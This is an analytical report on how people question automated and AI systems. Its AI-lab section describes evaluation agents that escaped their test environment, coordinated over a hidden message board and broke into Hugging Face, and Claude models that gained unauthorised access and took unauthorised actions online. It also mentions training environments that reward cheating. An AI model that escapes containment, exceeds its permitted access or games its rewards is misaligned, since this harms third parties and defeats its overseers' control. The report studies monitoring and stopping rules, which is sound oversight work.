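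The 14% is the most interesting number because it concerns something that happened rather than a feeling. It may also understate the problem. If it is a share of all respondents, most of them may never have reported an AI error. If 40% had, for example, then 35% of those who reported one were told to keep it quiet. The survey would be much more useful if it gave the percentage for people who had reported an error.

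KPMG, which also sells advice on AI, and the University of Melbourne ran a larger survey in 2025. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026) reports that 57% of employees in that survey had concealed their use of AI, 66% had relied on its output without properly checking it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. This supports the idea that managers don't see a good deal of AI use and error. It doesn't confirm GoTo's figures, because hiding that you used a tool isn't the same as hiding that it made a mistake.

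An employee who has hidden her use of a chatbot can't report that it invented a company policy without admitting that she used it. She has the same problem as a pilot who must admit a violation to report a confusing chart. UNLEASH in effect recommends a just culture for AI use at work. A company could go further and borrow the American waiver by not disciplining an employee for unauthorised but well-meant AI use if she reports the resulting error within ten days.

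## Questioning AI systems inside AI laboratories

Companies that build AI have to supervise systems that are new even to them. Much of this work now concerns AI agents, which use tools, for example to run code, and carry out multi-step tasks with little direction at each step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in.

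### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes two early sightings of the agents' activity. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and correctly concluded that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

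A week later, the agents' activity caused an internal server to fail. Responders found a serious compromise, took the server offline and rebuilt it with some fixes. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp why it mattered. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

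Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. It connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is true of July, but monitoring is harder to blame for the May and June cases, because somebody noticed both times.

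### Why nobody stopped the run

The decision of 27 June looks terrible in hindsight, but it may have seemed ordinary at the time. The evaluation was meant to test how well the models could hack, so suspicious activity from it had a ready explanation. Responders can often close an alert once they find its source, but in this case the evaluation that set off the alert was also the danger.

This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. It also doesn't say what the on-call staff knew about the May sighting, whether they could have stopped the run themselves, what the researchers would have lost if it had been stopped, or whether anyone disagreed. The word "advised" suggests that someone else may have had the authority to decide. Each possibility calls for a different remedy. Staff who misjudged the danger need better criteria, staff who lacked authority need more of it, and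 staff who expected trouble for interrupting an important run need managers who will support them.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both early sightings came before 7 July, so the request didn't cover them.

Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted the evaluations in early July, and the agents got out again a day after the evaluations resumed. A stop would have helped if the people who decided when to restart had then learned what the responders knew. A response in May might have done more, because OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access.

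OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its accompanying blog post uses the firmer "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Critics have a fair point that OpenAI didn't need hindsight to find unauthorised internet access alarming, since the test environment was supposed to prevent it. It was much less clear in May how dangerous the agents would become.

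### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff of concerning activity within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

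The 30-minute rule is the most important of these changes for the people on call. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas the new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop. Responders should also face less blame for a needless pause, since they are following the company's instructions.

OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate, cover employees' own observations as well as automated alerts, and name the teams that must take part. It will also specify who may pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the restart on 7 July went ahead without a crucial piece of information.

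The rule still has a weakness, because a team like the one on 27 June could explain an alert within half an hour and see no need to stop. Those responders identified what the agents were doing and let them continue, so the alert wasn't a false positive and the responders weren't obviously uncertain. OpenAI's planned list of triggers would cover this case because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, but the company was still developing the list in August.

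OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that is right, the page might not have prevented the breach. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, and no one stopped the run in response. A better test would be a drill in which responders receive a realistic alert during an important run and have to decide whether to interrupt it.

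OpenAI's announced changes deal mostly with alerts, procedures and authority, and very little with culture. OpenAI says it is still examining the operating practices that shaped its response. The plan doesn't mention how managers will treat someone who delays a launch with a pause that proves unnecessary, or whether the people who raised concerns in May and June received a reply.

### What Anthropic changed

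OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to look for similar cases. Anthropic found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in a misconfigured outside environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude model given internet access took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused hacking evaluations by outside partners, briefly paused its own, and stopped some riskier training for several weeks. It also built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous ones, to monitor the tests. When an agent tries to escape, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the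 environment is closed, and to run a monitor that ends the evaluation if the model goes out of bounds.

With this arrangement, the machine stops automatically, so a person no longer has to decide quickly whether to stop it. She still has to decide whether the alert was justified and whether the work may resume. This makes it easier to resist pressure from an impatient colleague, but it depends on the classifier detecting the problem.

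Anthropic also reports a human failure that resembles OpenAI's. Its models learn partly by practising in simulated task environments, and automated monitors flag environments that reward cheating. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed these flags as false positives and left flawed environments in training too long. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so the reviewers were probably short of time. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It doesn't say how many flags reviewers dismissed wrongly and how many rightly, so we can't tell how bad their judgement was.

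Some of Anthropic's best examples of stopping predate the July incidents. In February, the company threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, most of which was finished by early summer. These decisions show that the company sometimes slowed down when it saw a problem, though only Anthropic has given an account of them.

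The Office of Rep. Casar in the US House of Representatives was more critical in a follow-up letter, pointing out that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. The office saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic accepts part of this. It writes that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a later assessment, Anthropic adds that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. Because no one at the company had looked, staff had no chance to object during those three months.

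### Approving what an agent does

Most supervision of agents is routine. A programmer asks an agent to fix something, then repeatedly has to approve its commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

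Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of doubt.

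An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

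| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using the testers as a second check after the classifier would have added very little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, the testers caught six, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

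The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A long run of harmless requests probably has the same effect as the mostly reliable aids in the flight and life-support experiments.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to justify its new default, so these results need independent replication. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. A programmer might read a command more carefully if it could delete her company's database. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But a model graded these sessions, and because users chose their own mode, other differences between the sessions may explain part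 of the gap.

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before the change. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. A classifier is clearly an improvement on that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which seems right if requests for review are rare enough for people to read them.

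People can approve fewer of an AI system's actions and still supervise it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let it work without approval. As they gain experience, users seem to move from checking each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moment, or whether they had spotted an error or merely changed their minds.

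### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Programmers normally submit code as a pull request, a batch of proposed changes that a colleague can question before it is added to the shared code. Code review is one of the few parts of ordinary office work in which an organisation routinely asks someone to doubt a result. Reviewers now have much more code to handle.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked 802 developers and their 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

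The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
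| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled, so she questioned a smaller share of the code.

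Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat, which a manager could easily mistake for proof that the lost review didn't matter. A steady merge rate shows that the extra code was getting through, but it doesn't measure the code's quality because, as He and colleagues point out, the check itself changes when review becomes lenient or automated. For example, a reviewer who approves everything would produce a high merge rate even if the code were bad.

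The revert rate is more informative because it counts changes that someone later undid. If laxer review had let through many obviously broken changes, reverts should have risen, but their share of pull requests fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

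But people can only revert a faulty change if they notice the fault, and fewer people were looking. A security hole may cause no harm until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands may only become a problem when someone has to change it a year later. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, so they can't rule out that quality fell.

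Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written code. After the company announced its target, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review. They were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Review declined across the whole company because there was too much to read. The company had favourable conditions, including unlimited AI budgets, so it is a poor guide to the average firm, but perhaps a reasonable one to where AI laboratories are heading.

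Studies of open-source software give a less consistent picture. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got their pull requests through faster than core members. Agents may get simpler tasks, which would explain some of the speed, but it is less clear why contributors with little ownership should need less scrutiny.

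Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source projects at 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention, which is plausible. But regular contributors were also submitting much more code, and the rate could have fallen because reviewers made the same number of comments on longer changes, even if they read just as carefully.

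Most of the evidence from inside the laboratories is personal testimony. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". We can't judge from a few quotations how common this is. If it is common, asking staff to be braver about objecting won't help much, because they no longer have their own opinion of the code to defend.

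Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the team responsible to explain them without AI help. If the team can't, releases that depend on the work would have to wait until it can. The audits would give organisational backing to understanding, as productivity targets already do for output. Nobody has yet shown that such audits work. Bodkin and colleagues expect them to make staff check more, but the 1996 research they cite, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found only an association.

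### Where an employee can take a doubt

Alerts follow a set route to someone who can act on them, but an employee who thinks her managers have made the wrong decision, such as restarting a test too soon, may need a way to raise her concern with someone else. Until recently, AI companies offered few ways to do this, and some discouraged it. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released them from the promise.

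The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

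OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and later published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation. Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A channel for reporting breaches works best when the rules are clear. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the decision of 27 June might have struggled to name a rule that it broke, which is another reason to write down when a test must stop.

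California turned some of these promises into law with SB 53, in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

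The monthly update makes the regular replies that Daeunert recommends a legal duty. But the act's special protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An on-call security responder probably qualifies, but an ordinary researcher who comes across the same message board may not. The act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee would have found it hard to describe an agent that had briefly reached the internet in May as such a risk. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but only if they suspect a breach of the law.

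European law is broader in some ways. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees may also go straight to a public authority. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove that it had another reason. Since August 2026 this protection has covered breaches of the EU AI Act, and the European AI Office has its own channel for reports about AI models.

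The directive still works best for employees who can point to a breach of the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, while the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype. An employee may be right that such a model is dangerous but unsure whether the law protects her. The directive helps if she reasonably believed that her report was within its scope. In practice, it will also protect a worker in Paris more than one in San Francisco.

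Outsiders are pushing for more disclosure. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. Investigators with subpoena power could find out what the technical report leaves open about the decision in June. They could also make staff more careful about what they write down, including their doubts, unless the company applies something like a just culture to honest mistakes.

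### Speaking openly about the pace

In July 2026, AI company employees signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic wrote the following month that the letter called for greater coordination on the pace of AI development, and that many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. The company wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace as soon as possible.

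This is a real change from the anonymous signatures of 2024. Employees, at least at Anthropic, can evidently say in public that the industry is moving too fast. But signing takes less courage when their bosses have signed too. Employees can also call for everyone to slow down together without accusing any one company of a bad decision, and each company can agree with that call while waiting for the others to act.

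Anthropic usefully distinguishes coordinating the pace across the industry from choosing safety over speed within one company. The letter is mainly about the first. More convincing evidence of the second would be employees criticising a particular decision by their own employer, under their own names, and still having good careers there a year later.

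## How to tell whether questioning is real and sound

Operators who act on their doubts can make things worse when the automated system is right. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its staff question the right outputs, as well as whether they question any at all. In two well-known accidents, people acted against a system that would have kept them safe.

### Two accidents in which the machine was right

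On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied cooling water failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and began to replace the lost water, but the operators cut them back within a few minutes.

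The operators at Three Mile Island turned off the emergency cooling because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system, and their training had taught them not to let it fill. They had no gauge that showed how much water covered the core. A light suggested that a relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. About half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

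The operators at Three Mile Island lacked knowledge. More scepticism about automation wouldn't have helped them, because they doubted the pumps and believed the light. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake, which caused no serious damage because their reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning hadn't reached the control room at Three Mile Island. The crew of the Vincennes also acted against accurate data from their own system.

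Before a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev passenger jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, the Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from a controller and an automated system. The two aircraft were approaching each other at the same height. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, each aircraft's Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issued a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit the aircraft's climb or descent. The two systems had coordinated their advisories, so one told the 757 to descend and the other told the Tupolev to climb.

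The 757 crew obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, and the two aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators identified two immediate causes, which were that air traffic control noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew continued to descend after TCAS told them to climb.

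Someone in that cockpit did speak up, so the crew would have received credit under a measure that counted only challenges. They struggled because they had seconds to choose between two contradictory instructions, and the international guidance on which to follow was then unclear.

### Which instruction prevails

The International Civil Aviation Organization clarified its procedures in 2003, and guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now states that pilots "shall follow" a collision-avoidance advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, repeats this duty. American rules are slightly more flexible, allowing crews to decline an advisory if they believe that following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

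Coordination is a strong argument for obeying an advisory when both aircraft receive one. If each crew used its own judgement, both might descend, as happened over Überlingen. But in a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory in 84% of encounters. In those encounters, the case for obeying rests mainly on time and information, since a crew has a few seconds and often can't see the other aircraft.

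The rule is sound even if some advisories are unnecessary. About two thirds of those in the radar data were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues this instruction when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned height and another is flying at the next level, even if the controller has separated them correctly. Many of these advisories are probably needless, but a crew can't reliably identify them in time, and levelling off has little downside. At Three Mile Island, leaving the pumps on for a while would also have been far less dangerous than wrongly cutting them back.

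A strict rule suits TCAS because following a needless advisory is usually harmless, whereas following a false classification from Patriot could kill a friendly crew. An organisation can reasonably take away an operator's discretion in one situation and protect it in another, as long as it decides beforehand and trains people accordingly.

### How often pilots comply

Compliance with the rule is far from full, though estimates vary widely. Earlier sources cited in SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* put the share of advisories that pilots didn't follow anywhere from 1% to 35%. In the largest recent measurement, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

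| How compliance was measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Radar, required vertical speed reached at 8 seconds | 38% |
| Radar, at 12 seconds | 55% |
| Radar, at 16 seconds | 58% |
| Pilots' own reports in a survey | 85% |
| Simulator, average share of the advisory's duration spent in compliance | 96.6% |
| Simulator, runs with full compliance throughout | 68% |

The survey figure comes from EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, in which 3,800 pilots reported that 15% of advisories were not followed. The simulator figures come from Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), in which airline pilots flew in simulated traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth. Those pilots look almost perfect if one averages over time, but rather unreliable if one counts only flawless runs.

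The 38% is harsh on pilots. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to climb at 1,500. The standard model allows the pilot five seconds to react, and then expects the vertical speed to change by about 483 feet per minute each second. After eight seconds, the aircraft would be climbing at

−1,000 + 3 × 483 ≈ 450 feet per minute.

The pilot has done everything the model assumes, but the strict method classes the response as too weak. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's starting speed. With it, they counted far fewer responses in the wrong direction, and they suspect the strict method overcounts these. But with either method, pilots correctly followed no more than 33% of the advisories to climb or descend. IATA planned to add indicators based on the second method to its flight-data service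 for airlines in 2025.

Pilots in the survey most often said they had departed from an advisory because they could see the other aircraft (45% of cases). That explanation can't easily account for the radar results at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster and are harder to spot in time. Above about 29,000 feet, pilots had followed only four of 28 climb advisories at the eight-second mark.

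Lack of practice is another likely reason. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) describes an earlier version of the study, which found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would meet one about every nine years. EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that pilots don't know about in advance. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, a training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

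Radar records don't include pilots' reasons. A weak response could come from a pilot who disagreed with TCAS, one who was slow, or one who pulled too gently. Only the first was questioning the system. Records of overrides in other workplaces also leave out the reasons.

### Why an override rate says little

Suppose an automated system decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. Two reviewers see all 1,000, and each overrides 20. The first examines the evidence carefully, while the second picks 20 cases at random.

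| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 0.4 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 2 | 19.6 |
| Errors let through | 2 | 19.6 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 2%, the same as the system's error rate, but the random reviewer does more harm than having no reviewer at all. She raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to about 39, because she misses nearly all the system's errors and overturns about as many correct outputs. This assumes that each needless override replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. A manager who looked only at override rates might congratulate both reviewers.

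Measuring accuracy doesn't solve the problem either, because a reviewer who approves everything is right in 98% of these cases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a paper on AI-assisted decisions, makes the general point that accuracy and rates of agreement with an AI can hide a change in how much evidence people require.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for doubt

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that an override rate mixes together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to overseers who accept or reject a recommendation, though the overseers in that study are themselves language models. A hit is the rejection of a wrong output, and a false alarm is the rejection of a correct one. From these come two measures:

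- Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones.
- The response threshold, or criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects an output.

The formulas use z, which converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

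The careful reviewer has a hit rate of 18/20, or 90%, and a false-alarm rate of 2/980, or about 0.2%. Her d′ is 1.28 − (−2.87), or about 4.15, and her c is about 0.8. The random reviewer rejects 2% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones. Her d′ is therefore zero, which means she can't tell the two apart, and her c is about 2.05.

If a reviewer catches every error, z is infinite and the formula doesn't work. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. A reviewer who caught all 20 errors would get a hit rate of 97.5%.

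Real reviewers are rarely as good as the careful reviewer. The intensive-care physicians who stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones had a d′ of about 1.5 as a group. The next table shows how a hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 2 handles the same 1,000 cases at three different thresholds.

| Threshold | Errors caught, out of 20 | Needless overrides | Share of overrides justified |
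|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Medium | 14 | 65 | 17% |
| Low | 19 | 302 | 6% |

Her ability to tell errors from good work is the same in every row. If a manager urges her to be more sceptical, she moves down the table, catching more errors but also interrupting more good work. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, she needs a higher d′, which might come from better evidence, more time, or practice with feedback.

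The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. If a missed error is as bad as ten needless overrides, the medium threshold works best of these three. If it is as bad as 100, the low threshold works best. If the two mistakes are equally bad, even the high threshold is hardly better than approving everything.

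The design of a system can move the threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that when AI helped people test hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, their threshold was similar to the one they had without AI. *Beyond Accuracy* considers whether a long, rigorous-looking account of how an AI reached its answer makes errors harder to spot or makes overseers more suspicious. These two problems would need quite different remedies, and an organisation can't tell from an accuracy score which remedy it needs.

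The basic version of the theory has limits. It treats all errors as equally visible and counts a rejection as a success even if the reviewer then substitutes something worse. It also assumes that a reviewer's threshold stays constant, but the testers who approved an AI agent's commands blocked fewer dangerous ones as the session went on.

### Planting errors

To calculate a hit rate, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work it usually doesn't. Airports get round this with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then shows the screener that the threat was a test and whether she caught it. This gives airports a hit rate from normal shifts, and gives screeners feedback on threats they would otherwise almost never see.

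People checking for errors or threats tend to miss more of them when they are rare. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe's group found that much of this effect arose because people needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Planting threats may therefore improve screeners' vigilance as well as measure it. But if an organisation plants errors in a tenth of cases for a week, the result will probably overstate how well reviewers do when they meet the usual one error in a thousand.

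The tests need a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide for ranking staff. Estimating a hit rate of around 80% to within ten points takes about 60 planted errors, or two hours of a reviewer's time at two minutes each. This is practical for someone who handles 100 cases a day, but a crew that faces one real decision in several years would have to take the test in a simulator.

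Planted errors can also cause harm. An airport can delete a fictional gun from the screen, but a fictional overdose in a live patient's record might reach the patient. Hospitals would do better to use simulated patients, or to add a block that stops anyone from carrying out a planted order. Staff may also resent the tests as traps, particularly if managers use the results for discipline. It seems fairer to tell them that tests happen, though not when, and to use individual results for training.

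A good score covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. Before 2003, a test for Patriot crews might well have left out the false missile tracks that led to Lieutenant White's death. The score may also cover only part of the job. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These results show why an airport shouldn't treat its image-test scores as a measure of security, though they don't prove that the X-ray screeners were bad at reading images, because the tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches.

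### Asking staff

Questionnaires are cheaper than planting errors and cover things that planted errors mostly miss, such as whether people feel able to contradict a senior colleague. Edmondson's scale for psychological safety has seven statements, including that team members can bring up problems and tough issues and, scored in reverse, that it is difficult to ask other members for help. Safety-culture questionnaires are broader and also cover staffing, managers' priorities and what happens after an error.

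A questionnaire is reliable if its items give consistent answers, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Edmondson's scale has decent evidence for both, including the correlation with outside managers' ratings of learning behaviour. It is a reasonable measure of how a team feels, but none of its seven statements mentions stopping a machine, so this evidence doesn't show that it measures whether the team will do so.

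Small changes in a survey's wording can greatly change its results. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality runs the best-known survey of hospital safety culture. In the 2010s, roughly half of the staff in its national database said they usually felt free to question the decisions or actions of people with more authority. In the revised version, released in 2019, staff are instead asked whether they speak up when someone with more authority does something unsafe for patients, and a clear majority say they usually do.

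If a hospital's figure is higher for the newer question than for the older one, this is probably because the newer question is easier to agree with, not because staff have become braver. The newer question describes an act that is plainly unsafe, whereas the older one included decisions that were merely doubtful. First officers in the NTSB's accident study also left errors of judgement unchallenged far more often than errors of procedure. Doubts about an automated system's output will often concern debatable matters, so the older question is probably the better guide to whether staff would voice them.

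People are also poor at predicting what they will do. In a study that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a caller who claimed to be a doctor told 22 hospital nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to do so when a researcher stopped them. When Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 predicted they would refuse.

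A 1977 study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson found the opposite of Hofling's older result. When the drug was familiar and nurses could talk to colleagues, 16 of 18 didn't go along with an excessive dose. Nurses may have changed since Hofling's study, but his nurses also didn't know the drug and couldn't consult colleagues. A question about willingness in general can't capture differences like these, and neither can the recent nurse surveys on AI, which also measured intentions.

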